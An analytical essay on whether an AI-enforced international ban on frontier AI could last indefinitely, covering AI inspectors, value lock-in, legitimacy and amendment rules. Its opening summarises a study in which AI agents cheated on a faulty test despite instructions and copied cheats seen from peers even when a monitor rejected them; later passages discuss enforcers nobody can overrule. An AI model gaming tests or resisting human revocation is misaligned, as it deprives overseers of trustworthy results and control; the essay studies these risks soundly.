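A world inspectorate would use thousands of AI agents, which might behave differently together than they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, and only code that cheated could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

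In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

The most relevant experiment for a treaty added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves, even though the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected the cheat they had seen. So a monitor can detect nearly all cheating and still fail to stop it from spreading.

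Vaid also found several things that helped. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others followed. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Handing the work to a new agent helped too. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The rate fell to 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

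All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents were doing the work rather than inspecting it. The results therefore do not show that AI inspectors would start letting violations pass. But they suggest that an inspectorate should test its agents in groups, and they are another reason to erase an inspector's memory after each visit.

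But inspectors that never share anything can't combine their evidence. A secret project might buy chips in one country, electricity in another and expertise in a third, and no single inspection would reveal it. An inspectorate could keep the sealed inspectors apart and send their verdicts to human analysts, who would use other AI systems to look for patterns. Those systems would have to share information, which would expose them more to each other's mistakes, but they would have no power to clear or punish anyone.

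### Keeping up without losing control

If governments keep using an AI inspector that they have tested for years, it will gradually become less effective, because hidden projects may have stronger AI to help them and better algorithms will leave smaller traces. A stronger replacement would probably be harder to check, and AISI sees no sign that the trend towards harder-to-check models will reverse by itself.

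Governments could have the old AI inspector and human experts test each new one before it sees any real evidence. This would work as long as each new model was only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older model could still recognise its faults. Nobody knows how large a step would be safe, or whether the inspectors would keep their original purpose through centuries of replacements. Governments could upgrade less often, but that would give hidden projects more time to get ahead of the inspectors.

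## Could such an arrangement last indefinitely?

An inspectorate that has to replace its AI systems every few years might not keep the same purpose for centuries. Some researchers think AGI would solve this problem, because it could preserve an institution's goals and would never have to be retired. They argue that an institution built on AGI could last for millions of years.

### The argument for AI-enabled lock-in

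*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), the best-known case that such arrangements could last, argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of goals perfectly, far into the future. People could then build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

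Today, the goals of an institution's founders survive only in documents and in successors who understand them imperfectly. An AGI's goals would be part of its weights, a file that engineers could copy exactly, comparing the copies and repairing any that had changed. The same AGI could do the same job for a thousand years, so no new generation of staff would arrive with other aims. If the institution also controlled most of the world's military power, it could stop rebels at home and would have no serious rival abroad.

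In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a power that dominates the world could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then either let the AGI run the country or design every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in several places and, as the working systems learn and change, reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

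Two countries could do much the same with a treaty, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks such verification would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AGI's goals from its weights.

These conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to know how to reliably give an AGI a chosen goal, and many supporters of restraint are still waiting for that knowledge. Governments then have to give the AGI enough force to defeat any challenger. Even a regime that lasted a trillion years would not be permanent. A regime with the same chance of failing every year would need that chance to be below about 1 in 9.5 million to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years.

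The argument is mainly about what is technically possible. Whether governments could deliberately build such an institution, and whether it would keep enforcing the rules they intended, are separate questions that depend on different evidence.

### Why past regimes changed course

No government has lasted anywhere near that long. The economist Bryan Caplan examined the reasons in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), asking whether the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or could have lasted much longer.

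Caplan concluded that the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes could have lasted. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of their people starved. The big changes came under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In Caplan's view, the old policies could have continued, but the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them.

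Caplan thinks the main reason was that freer countries existed alongside these regimes. Those countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the people most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its neighbours until they could overthrow it at little risk. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Stagnation might even help it survive, because its leaders would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes were dangerous.

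Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate rose to 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1 percent if the number did not fall. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a rough figure of below 1 percent for stable totalitarianism. These are guesses about something far harsher than a ban on frontier AI, and Caplan says there are very few historical cases. But the 250-fold gap between his two conditional estimates shows how much he thinks the risk depends on outside competition.

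Staffing the inspectorate with AI would address the problem of succession within it. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime would find it much easier to ensure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones. But the member governments would still change leaders every few years.

A worldwide ban would also leave no country with unrestricted AI for others to compare themselves with. Governments would not be tempted to leave by seeing another country get rich from it, but they also would not see a disaster that reminded them why the ban existed. After two centuries without one, new leaders might reasonably wonder whether the danger had ever been real.

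### How long could the files survive?

Storage is the easiest part of the argument to check. Suppose an institution keeps copies of its founding AI at ten sites and replaces any lost copies at the end of each year. If each site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, the chance is about one in 100 million. If the institution also added a site every year, the yearly chances would add up to a finite total, and the files could last forever.

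The result depends almost entirely on the copies failing independently. If a faulty repair program had a one in a million chance each year of corrupting every copy, the files would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years, however many sites stored them.

There are physical limits too. MacAskill expects advanced technology to make almost any environmental danger predictable and manageable, but notes that the Earth will remain habitable for only hundreds of millions of years. Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. These limits mean that no arrangement on Earth could last forever, but they hardly matter to a treaty meant to last ten thousand years.

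Preserving goals for a very long time therefore looks physically possible. It is less certain that a working institution could last as long, because nobody has run an AGI with a verified goal for even a decade. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that his main account of this was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. He had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*. That paper makes the case in more detail, but its argument is still about machines that nobody has built.

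### What would an exact copy preserve?

Suppose the founders ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and store copies of the ban in a thousand places. Two centuries later, one laboratory combines several small, legal models into a powerful system without any further training. Another runs a model that keeps learning from its conversations, so nobody can say when its training ended. Every copy of the ban is still intact, but its wording doesn't settle whether either system is allowed.

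The limit would also stop working as training became more efficient, unless the enforcer had the authority to lower it. But what is allowed would then depend on the enforcer's judgement as well as on the written rules.

Defenders of the lock-in argument would reply that the institution can store the judgement too. Finnveden and colleagues have in mind goal specifications much more detailed than a legal text, and the founders in MacAskill's scenario would store the AGI that understood their constitution. Given the same evidence, that AGI could give the same ruling in any century, whereas a human court changes as its judges are replaced.

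This is a good answer to the worry about inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the AGI would rule as the founders wanted, because they could test it only on cases they could imagine. The founders may also have wanted different things. American and Chinese negotiators might accept a sentence because each side can read it in its own way. The AGI would have to adopt one reading, and the government that read it differently might not find out until the first serious dispute.

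MacAskill suggests that the US Constitution may turn out to be an early example of lock-in, since its liberal values have lasted "in modified but recognisable form" for about 250 years. A country can change its idea of free speech and still be recognisably liberal. But a treaty to prevent catastrophe may stop working if it is modified much, because a ban on dangerous AI fails if it comes to permit even one dangerous system.

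His broader claim, persistent path-dependence, is also weaker than permanence because it doesn't require any rule from this century to survive. He means that events this century could predictably affect how good civilisation is in the very distant future. For instance, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, the result might matter for millions of years even if the system of government changed dramatically.

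Society would keep changing even if the AI enforcer's values did not. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled how norms might develop in a population that uses AI frequently, and they warn of value lock-in when developers align AI to values that do not adapt. Their evidence comes from equations and simulations, not real populations, but it suggests that a permanent regime would face a risk whether or not its enforcer adapted. An enforcer that never adapted would apply the founders' ideas about privacy or acceptable risk to people who no longer shared them, while people might gradually persuade an adaptable one to allow what the founders would have refused.

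### Keeping the goal through upgrades

Keeping up with violators would probably require new models, and each one is a chance for the goal to change.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, including how that guarantee could carry over to new generations of AI. One possible solution is an AI system that helps build a successor only if the successor will carry the same guarantee. If this worked every time, the guarantee would pass from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult, because developers cannot yet make even one generation of models reliably refuse forbidden requests.

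Small risks of failure would add up. If an institution replaced its AI every five years and each replacement had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the goal intact, the goal would have an 82 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years but only a 14 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

MacAskill's plan to reload the original AI should help limit gradual drift. Suppose engineers can measure how much two models' goals differ, and they approve any new model that differs from the last by less than 1 percent. After 100 replacements, the goals could be very different from the original's even though every model passed. If the engineers instead compared each new model with the original, every approved model would differ from it by less than 1 percent.

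The original AI might not be able to judge a successor centuries more advanced than itself. It could ask newer systems to explain how the successor works, but those are the systems it is supposed to be checking. The institution could avoid the problem by stopping upgrades, but that would be safe only if violators had also stopped improving their own AI.

Preserving the original goal perfectly would be a disadvantage if the goal contained a mistake. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents, and a guarantee designed to last through every generation would suppress that ability. The founders could keep a way to correct the goal, but, as with the update channel for locked chips, whoever controlled it could also use it to make other changes.

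### Could governments build it on purpose?

Even with the technology, governments would have to believe each other's promises long enough to set up the system. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties. A state's behaviour today is poor evidence of how it will act once AI has made it far more powerful, and its leaders or their aims may change in the meantime. Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev all departed sharply from their predecessors' policies.

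Making sacrifices to show good faith would not reassure rivals much. A government that secretly plans to break the treaty as soon as it has an overwhelming lead has even more to gain than an honest government from avoiding a war before then, so it will make any sacrifice an honest government would. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt that anyone could gain such a lead, or expect it to be temporary. In that case a promise has to hold only until the situation changes, which may be enough for a treaty meant to last a few decades. A permanent treaty has to hold whatever happens later.

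States could try to make violations impossible instead of just unattractive. Rivals would then need to know that no declared powerful AI system could or would help break the treaty, and that there were no secret ones. They would also have to keep checking, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse to help.

The treaty that MacAskill describes would hold because every military and police AI in both countries would enforce it. Under the three proposals for controlling AI, members would keep their own armies, and a government that changed its mind could still expel the inspectors. Putting those armies under the treaty's control would prevent this, but it is a far larger concession than closing a laboratory. A regime that covers only frontier AI therefore depends on its members' continued support. To survive without that support, it would need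 much more power than the proposals give it.

Governments might arrive at such a regime gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this view, the decisive step could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

For the leaders to last forever, their chance of failure has to shrink from one period to the next, even if the periods keep getting longer. If they always had a 90 percent chance of getting through each period, they would have a 48 percent chance of lasting 1,270 years and a 17 percent chance of lasting 1.3 million, and would be certain to fall eventually. If the chance of failure started at 10 percent and halved each period, they would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

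The first stage of this process is also disputed. MacAskill expects that if AI starts improving itself very rapidly, even a small lead could soon become decisive, leaving one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. Hanson doubts that any AI will pull ahead so suddenly, and says MacAskill has not shown how a power with stable values could take over everywhere by another route. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that a country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to reorder world politics. If Hanson and Caplan are right, a lasting regime would need agreement among rivals, which would make the problem of broken promises much harder to avoid.

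### New inventions and distant settlements

Even a united and loyal regime could fail because someone discovered a way to build dangerous AI that its inspectors did not know how to detect. MacAskill replies that civilisation may eventually reach what he calls technological maturity, when it has made all the major discoveries it can and new technology is no longer disruptive. Long before then, advanced AI might foresee most of the surprises.

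If the number of dangerous discoveries is finite, the risk from them ends once they have all been made. If 20 remain, for example, and each has a 2 percent chance of breaking the regime, the regime has about a 67 percent chance of surviving them all, and would face no further risk from new inventions after that. Nobody knows how many remain, or whether technological maturity is a few centuries or a hundred thousand years away. A ban on frontier AI would probably delay maturity, since MacAskill expects AI to make most of the discoveries. Caplan's stagnant world government would never reach maturity, so the remaining discoveries would still be there for anyone who resumed the search.

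Space settlement would make enforcement harder. A radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so if settlers there broke the rules, people on Earth would not find out for more than four years, and their orders would take just as long to arrive. MacAskill thinks settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after rapid AI progress. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

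The number of settlements matters as well as the distance. If there were a million settlements, and each had a one in a million chance of breaking away in a given year, there would be a 63 percent chance every year that at least one did. If the number of settlements doubled each century, each one's chance would have to fall by more than half per century to bring the total risk down.

The regime could respond by sending a copy of its enforcer with every expedition, so that no settlement had to wait for orders. MacAskill also suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, which would let whoever settled them first keep them indefinitely. Strong defences would protect a breakaway settlement as well as a loyal one, but they might also stop a dangerous AI from spreading to other stars, so that a local failure would not end the regime everywhere. Whether defenders will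 have this advantage depends on future weapons, and MacAskill notes that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

### Which risks could keep shrinking?

For a regime to have any chance of lasting forever, its yearly hazards (the chance of collapse each year, given survival until then) must have a finite sum. Some serious risks are compatible with this because the founders take them only once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the original AGI has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed one has a 1 percent chance of causing a collapse each year. The regime would still have a 90 percent chance of lasting forever if nothing else could go wrong. Recurring risks, such as those from elections, upgrades and accidents, keep the yearly hazard permanently above some minimum.

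| Source of failure | What could keep reducing it | What could leave a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the stored goals | More copies at separate sites | A fault that can reach every site |
| Disloyal staff | AI staff with unchanging goals | Human officials who can overrule them |
| Drift during upgrades | Fewer upgrades, checked against the original | An endless contest with improving violators |
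| Cases the rules do not settle | Slower social and technical change | A society that keeps changing |
| Members that change their aims | Enforcement that members cannot obstruct | National armies and chip factories |
| New routes to dangerous AI | A limited number of remaining discoveries | Methods that keep getting cheaper and spread |
| Distant settlements | Local enforcers that improve faster than settlements multiply | Long delays and strong local defences |

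AI seems best suited to reducing the risks of lost files and disloyal staff, and the lock-in argument is most convincing for those risks. Under the three proposals, the most likely source of risk that can't be reduced below some level is member governments changing their aims, because they would keep their armies, factories and freedom to choose new leaders. If the resulting risk of an irreparable collapse never shrank, it would eventually end the regime, however reliable the machines were.

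Lock-in of this kind also can't begin until somebody knows how to build AGI with a chosen goal. Until then the regime would have to rely on fallible monitors, ageing chips and ordinary politics. If that period lasted 30 years, with a 1 percent chance of collapse each year, the regime would have a 74 percent chance of surviving it, so its chance of lasting indefinitely could be no higher than that. By then, states that only wanted to hold out until AI was safe might already have what they were waiting for.

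## Could it rightfully bind everyone, including future generations?

An arrangement that lasted for centuries would bind people whose countries never joined it and people born long after its founders died. Having enough chips, inspectors and weapons to make them comply would not give the arrangement the right to do so.

### The right to rule

An institution that can rightfully bind people has what philosophers call legitimacy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane give two conditions for it. The institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalising people who break them. The people under the rules must also have a moral reason to obey, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on whether they like a particular rule. People who join a club and accept its rules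 have this kind of reason. An armed robber's victim has a reason to hand over the money, but the robber has no right to it.

Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. People disagree so much about what justice requires that they would never support any international institution if it first had to be fully just.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their test of legitimacy with bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, which rarely use force. A regime that could switch off a country's computers, or bomb a data centre as MIRI's draft treaty allows, would act much more like a government, so people should require it to pass at least this test.

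### Whose agreement counts?

Traditionally, an international body is considered legitimate if states have agreed to it. Buchanan and Keohane reject this because a government that abuses its own citizens has no rightful authority to pass on to such a body. An AI treaty would achieve little without China, so China's signature would make the regime workable. But China is not a democracy, so on Buchanan and Keohane's view its signature would not give Chinese citizens any more reason to accept the regime.

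They give more weight to the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But even this consent is not enough. A small democracy would lose so much by staying out of the World Trade Organization that its decision to join is hardly voluntary. The pressure to accept an AI regime would be at least as strong. Under Forethought's plan, countries that broke the rules would lose all trade connected with AI. Under MIRI's draft, only the United States and China would start with seats on the Executive Council. Countries such as Kenya and Peru would live with limits set by others whether or not they signed.

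A worldwide vote would not solve the problem at present. Many governments would not allow a free vote, and the world's eight billion people have no shared press or political community in which to debate the question beforehand.

Buchanan and Keohane therefore combine democratic consent with several other tests. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that don't fall far short of what a feasible alternative would provide, and it must broadly follow its own rules. Outsiders must be able to find out what it is doing, criticise it, and get its goals changed. An institution can pass these tests to different degrees, and one that fails a test may still be legitimate if the alternative is grim enough and the institution is able and willing to correct the fault. Supporters of permanent AI control would probably rely on this exception, but a regime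 that entrenches itself might not qualify because it might no longer be correctable.

### How an exclusive developer would score

The main benefit of an exclusive developer would be preventing a catastrophe, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. The developer's supporters would have to show that it prevented more harm than national regulation or better defences would have. That comparison could change over time. If researchers found safe methods and everyone adopted them, the developer would lose its main claim to rule, even if its own conduct had not changed.

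Accountability requires a standard of conduct, information about whether officials are meeting it, and somebody who can penalise them if they aren't. It also matters who can impose the penalties. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mostly to the countries that give it the most money. Forethought's project would likewise answer mainly to the United States, its majority shareholder. Countries outside the project would have few ways to penalise the only organisation with frontier AI.

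Openness is harder still, because an exclusive developer could not publish its weights or its most dangerous methods, and a sealed AI inspector would give a verdict without showing the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane say that people should distrust an institution that withholds information, just as a buyer should distrust a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. But an AI regime would have legitimate reasons for secrecy, so outsiders could not tell from secrecy alone whether it was careful or abusive. The regime could reduce the problem by publishing its limits, the reasons for them, every penalty it imposed and the number of false alarms. Auditors chosen by countries with no share in the project could inspect the rest.

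### The case for coercion

Leaving developers alone does not respect everybody's consent either. A misaligned system that escapes a company's control may kill people in countries that had no say in the project and no way to avoid the risk. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of imposing extreme danger on people without their consent. Some people inside the companies also want outsiders to stop them. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they are in a race they cannot safely slow on their own.

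John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may use force against a person to prevent harm to others. On that principle, a ban on dangerous training can bind a developer who doesn't consent to it, just as a speed limit binds a reckless driver. A country's right to govern itself is limited in a similar way. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a democracy that wages an unjust war and objects to an institution set up to restrain such wars. Its objections would do little to discredit the institution.

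The argument depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 800,000 deaths on average, and hardly anyone would think a company had the right to go ahead. But if the chance were one in a billion, the average would still be eight deaths, and the same reasoning would justify force against almost any experiment for which someone could imagine a disastrous outcome.

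Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn against this use of expected values. The probabilities of such catastrophes are mostly guesses, and putting numbers on them makes the guesses look scientific. They suggest that a danger should have to pass a threshold of plausibility before society devotes large resources to it. They also considered the argument that AI could cause extinction far from complete. Since then, several heads of leading AI companies have called for restraint, which makes the danger harder to dismiss but doesn't show how likely it is.

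The same argument applies to the exclusive developer. Forethought's project would eventually build superintelligence, and a fatal mistake there would kill the same people as one at a private company. Most of them would live in countries with almost no influence over the project. Force is therefore easier to justify when it enforces a ban on every developer, because the enforcers would not be taking the risk they forbid others to take.

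### What people would give up

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study such catastrophes, worry that attempts to prevent them will do great harm. Governments often respond to threats with emergency powers that outlast the emergency, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions came to support a vast surveillance network. The country also gave the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons because it feared nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster.

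They apply this criticism to Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance, which they think could help aspiring autocrats. They found little evidence that mass surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also point out that the people most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as armies, powerful states and huge technology firms, often run the surveillance themselves.

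But Cremer and Kemp also complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. So they might well support a ban on frontier AI while rejecting much of the proposed enforcement. It is doubtful whether such a ban would hold, because AI has far greater military and commercial value than weather modification.

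Surveillance would also become more burdensome as training got cheaper, because inspectors would have to look beyond large data centres to researchers' conversations and perhaps home computers. Buchanan and Keohane's minimum standard gives little protection against such surveillance. The rights they treat as least controversial are physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery and forced work. A regime could read every researcher's messages without violating any of these, though Buchanan and Keohane expect institutions to meet higher standards as agreement about rights grows.

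People would also lose whatever good the forbidden systems might have done. About 60 million people die each year. If safe frontier AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, every unnecessary year of a ban would result in about six million preventable deaths. Countries with few doctors might lose the most, and they would have little influence over when the ban ended. An exclusive developer could reduce this loss by sharing the medical discoveries it judged safe.

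Finally, people could not escape a worldwide ban by moving to another country, as they sometimes can with a national law they dislike. Even a state that formally withdrew from MIRI's treaty would have to give up its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that if one power absorbed all the others, its laws would lose force as its territory grew, and it would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. He preferred a league of free states, though he admitted that war could always break out again. An AI regime would be much narrower than the state he feared, since its members would keep their own laws on nearly everything else. But Kant expected distance to weaken a world government. Chip locks would work as well in remote countries as in the capital,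 so a despotism that used them might not collapse.

### Is handing decisions to AI different?

All these objections would apply even to a regime run entirely by people. Giving authority to AI raises another, which became the subject of a public quarrel in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

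Mills also cited remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

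Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He argued that the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its reporting.

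Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supported a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

For a treaty, the powers that governments give an AI system matter more than what any executive privately believes. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but doesn't settle the hardest case, because enforcing a treaty is both. A better dividing line is whether people can take the power back. A city that lets an AI drive its buses has given up many decisions, but it can cancel the arrangement next week. If the AI could prevent the city from cancelling, the city would have handed over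 authority, even if the AI only drove buses.

By this standard, a sealed inspector that answers YES or NO raises no special problem of legitimacy. An automatic enforcer could also be acceptable if officials can reverse its penalties quickly enough to prevent serious harm. A treaty AI that nobody can overrule would not be acceptable, because governments would have given up self-determination for security, an exchange that Amodei said society should never make.

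People also need to know when to use their power to revoke. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". An off-switch is of little use to officials who cannot tell whether the enforcer has made a mistake, or who cannot do the enforcer's work after turning it off. The regime would therefore need human inspectors who regularly investigated cases without AI, even if they were slower and missed more violations.

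A defender of AI rule could say that people would be better off under a wise and incorruptible enforcer than under politicians. Teslo (2026) replies in *Handing over humanity* that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. This objection doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes. Others treat the outcome as unavoidable. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the industry's "silent consensus" and urged a Harvard audience to reject it. He said people share it because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). People who accept something only because they believe they can't prevent it have not consented to it.

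Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the critics have no workable alternative. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad. A restraint regime is one way to carry out that plan. But if governments made the regime permanent by giving an AI enforcer irrevocable power, they would bring about a version of the handover they had set out to avoid.

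### Binding people who are not yet born

Future people can't consent or vote. In 1784 Kant argued that a group of clergy could not commit itself forever to a fixed doctrine. He thought any such contract was void, because one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors. Five years later Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

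Extinction would bind future generations far more tightly than any treaty, because an unwise ban can be lifted but extinction can't be reversed. This is a strong argument for having a ban and passing it on to the next generation. It is a much weaker argument for making the ban impossible to repeal, because it depends on later generations being able to lift an unwise ban.

The features that stop a regime from failing can also stop people from fixing it. Buchanan and Keohane make openness to revision a condition of legitimacy, because nobody yet knows what the proper goals of global institutions are. They mention that members could periodically reaffirm the treaty. But each reaffirmation is a chance to abandon it by mistake. If members had to renew a treaty every 20 years and had a 95 percent chance of doing so each time, it would have only an 8 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Refusing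 to renew would be harmless if the danger had already passed.

Cremer and Kemp offer some reason to hope that members would keep renewing the treaty. They argue that voters are often more averse to catastrophic risks than their governments, and that people who take part in organised deliberation tend to become more concerned and more willing to act. But their examples, which include citizens' assemblies on climate change, involve people who could see evidence of the danger. Citizens living under a long and successful ban might not see such evidence.

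### Ways to protect a rule

Constitutions have faced the same conflict. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and found that about half were gone by the age of 19, the lifespan Jefferson had proposed. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.6 percent a year. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed, and drafted with the participation of more of society. One likely explanation is that people who cannot amend a constitution eventually replace it.

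Their results are correlations, and losing a constitution is rarely a catastrophe. Still, the results count against the idea that the most rigid treaty would last longest. Automated enforcement might let a rigid treaty survive with its mistakes uncorrected, because a government can set aside a constitution more easily than it can replace millions of locked chips.

Germany's Basic Law was adopted in 1949, after the Nazis had dismantled democracy partly by legal means. Parliament can amend most of it by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and has done so more than 60 times. But Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects basic principles such as human dignity and democracy. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lose its force when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would limit the people too, but the text at least provides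 for an authority above parliament. An AI treaty has no equivalent, because there is no world electorate that could replace the treaty.

Supermajorities make change difficult without forbidding it. Suppose nine governments vote on proposals to change a ban. When a change would be a mistake, each government has a 30 percent chance of supporting it anyway. When the change would repair a real flaw, each has an 80 percent chance of supporting it. If they decide independently, the results are:

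| Votes needed out of nine | Chance that a mistaken change passes | Chance that a needed repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 98% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 91% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 74% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 44% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 13% |

If a mistaken proposal came up every ten years and needed six votes, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one passed within 1,000 years. Requiring eight votes would reduce the chance to 4 percent, but if governments also voted on a repair every ten years, they would take about 23 years on average to pass it. That delay may be tolerable for a needless restriction on medical research, but it could be disastrous for a compute limit that has become too high. Real governments also vote in blocs, and those that benefit from a flaw would be the least likely to repair it.

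A treaty could make it easier to tighten limits than to loosen them. MIRI's draft partly does this by letting the head of its technical body tighten limits temporarily. If such changes did not expire, they could accumulate like the emergency powers that Cremer and Kemp describe.

A sunset date ends a rule unless members renew it, while a scheduled review leaves the rule in force unless members change it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has used both. It came into force in 1970, and members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which they did indefinitely in 1995. They still review the treaty every five years, but countries without nuclear weapons can no longer press the nuclear powers to disarm by threatening not to renew it. A sunset date gives weaker members bargaining power because stronger members need their agreement to continue, but it could also let them end a treaty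 that everyone needs.

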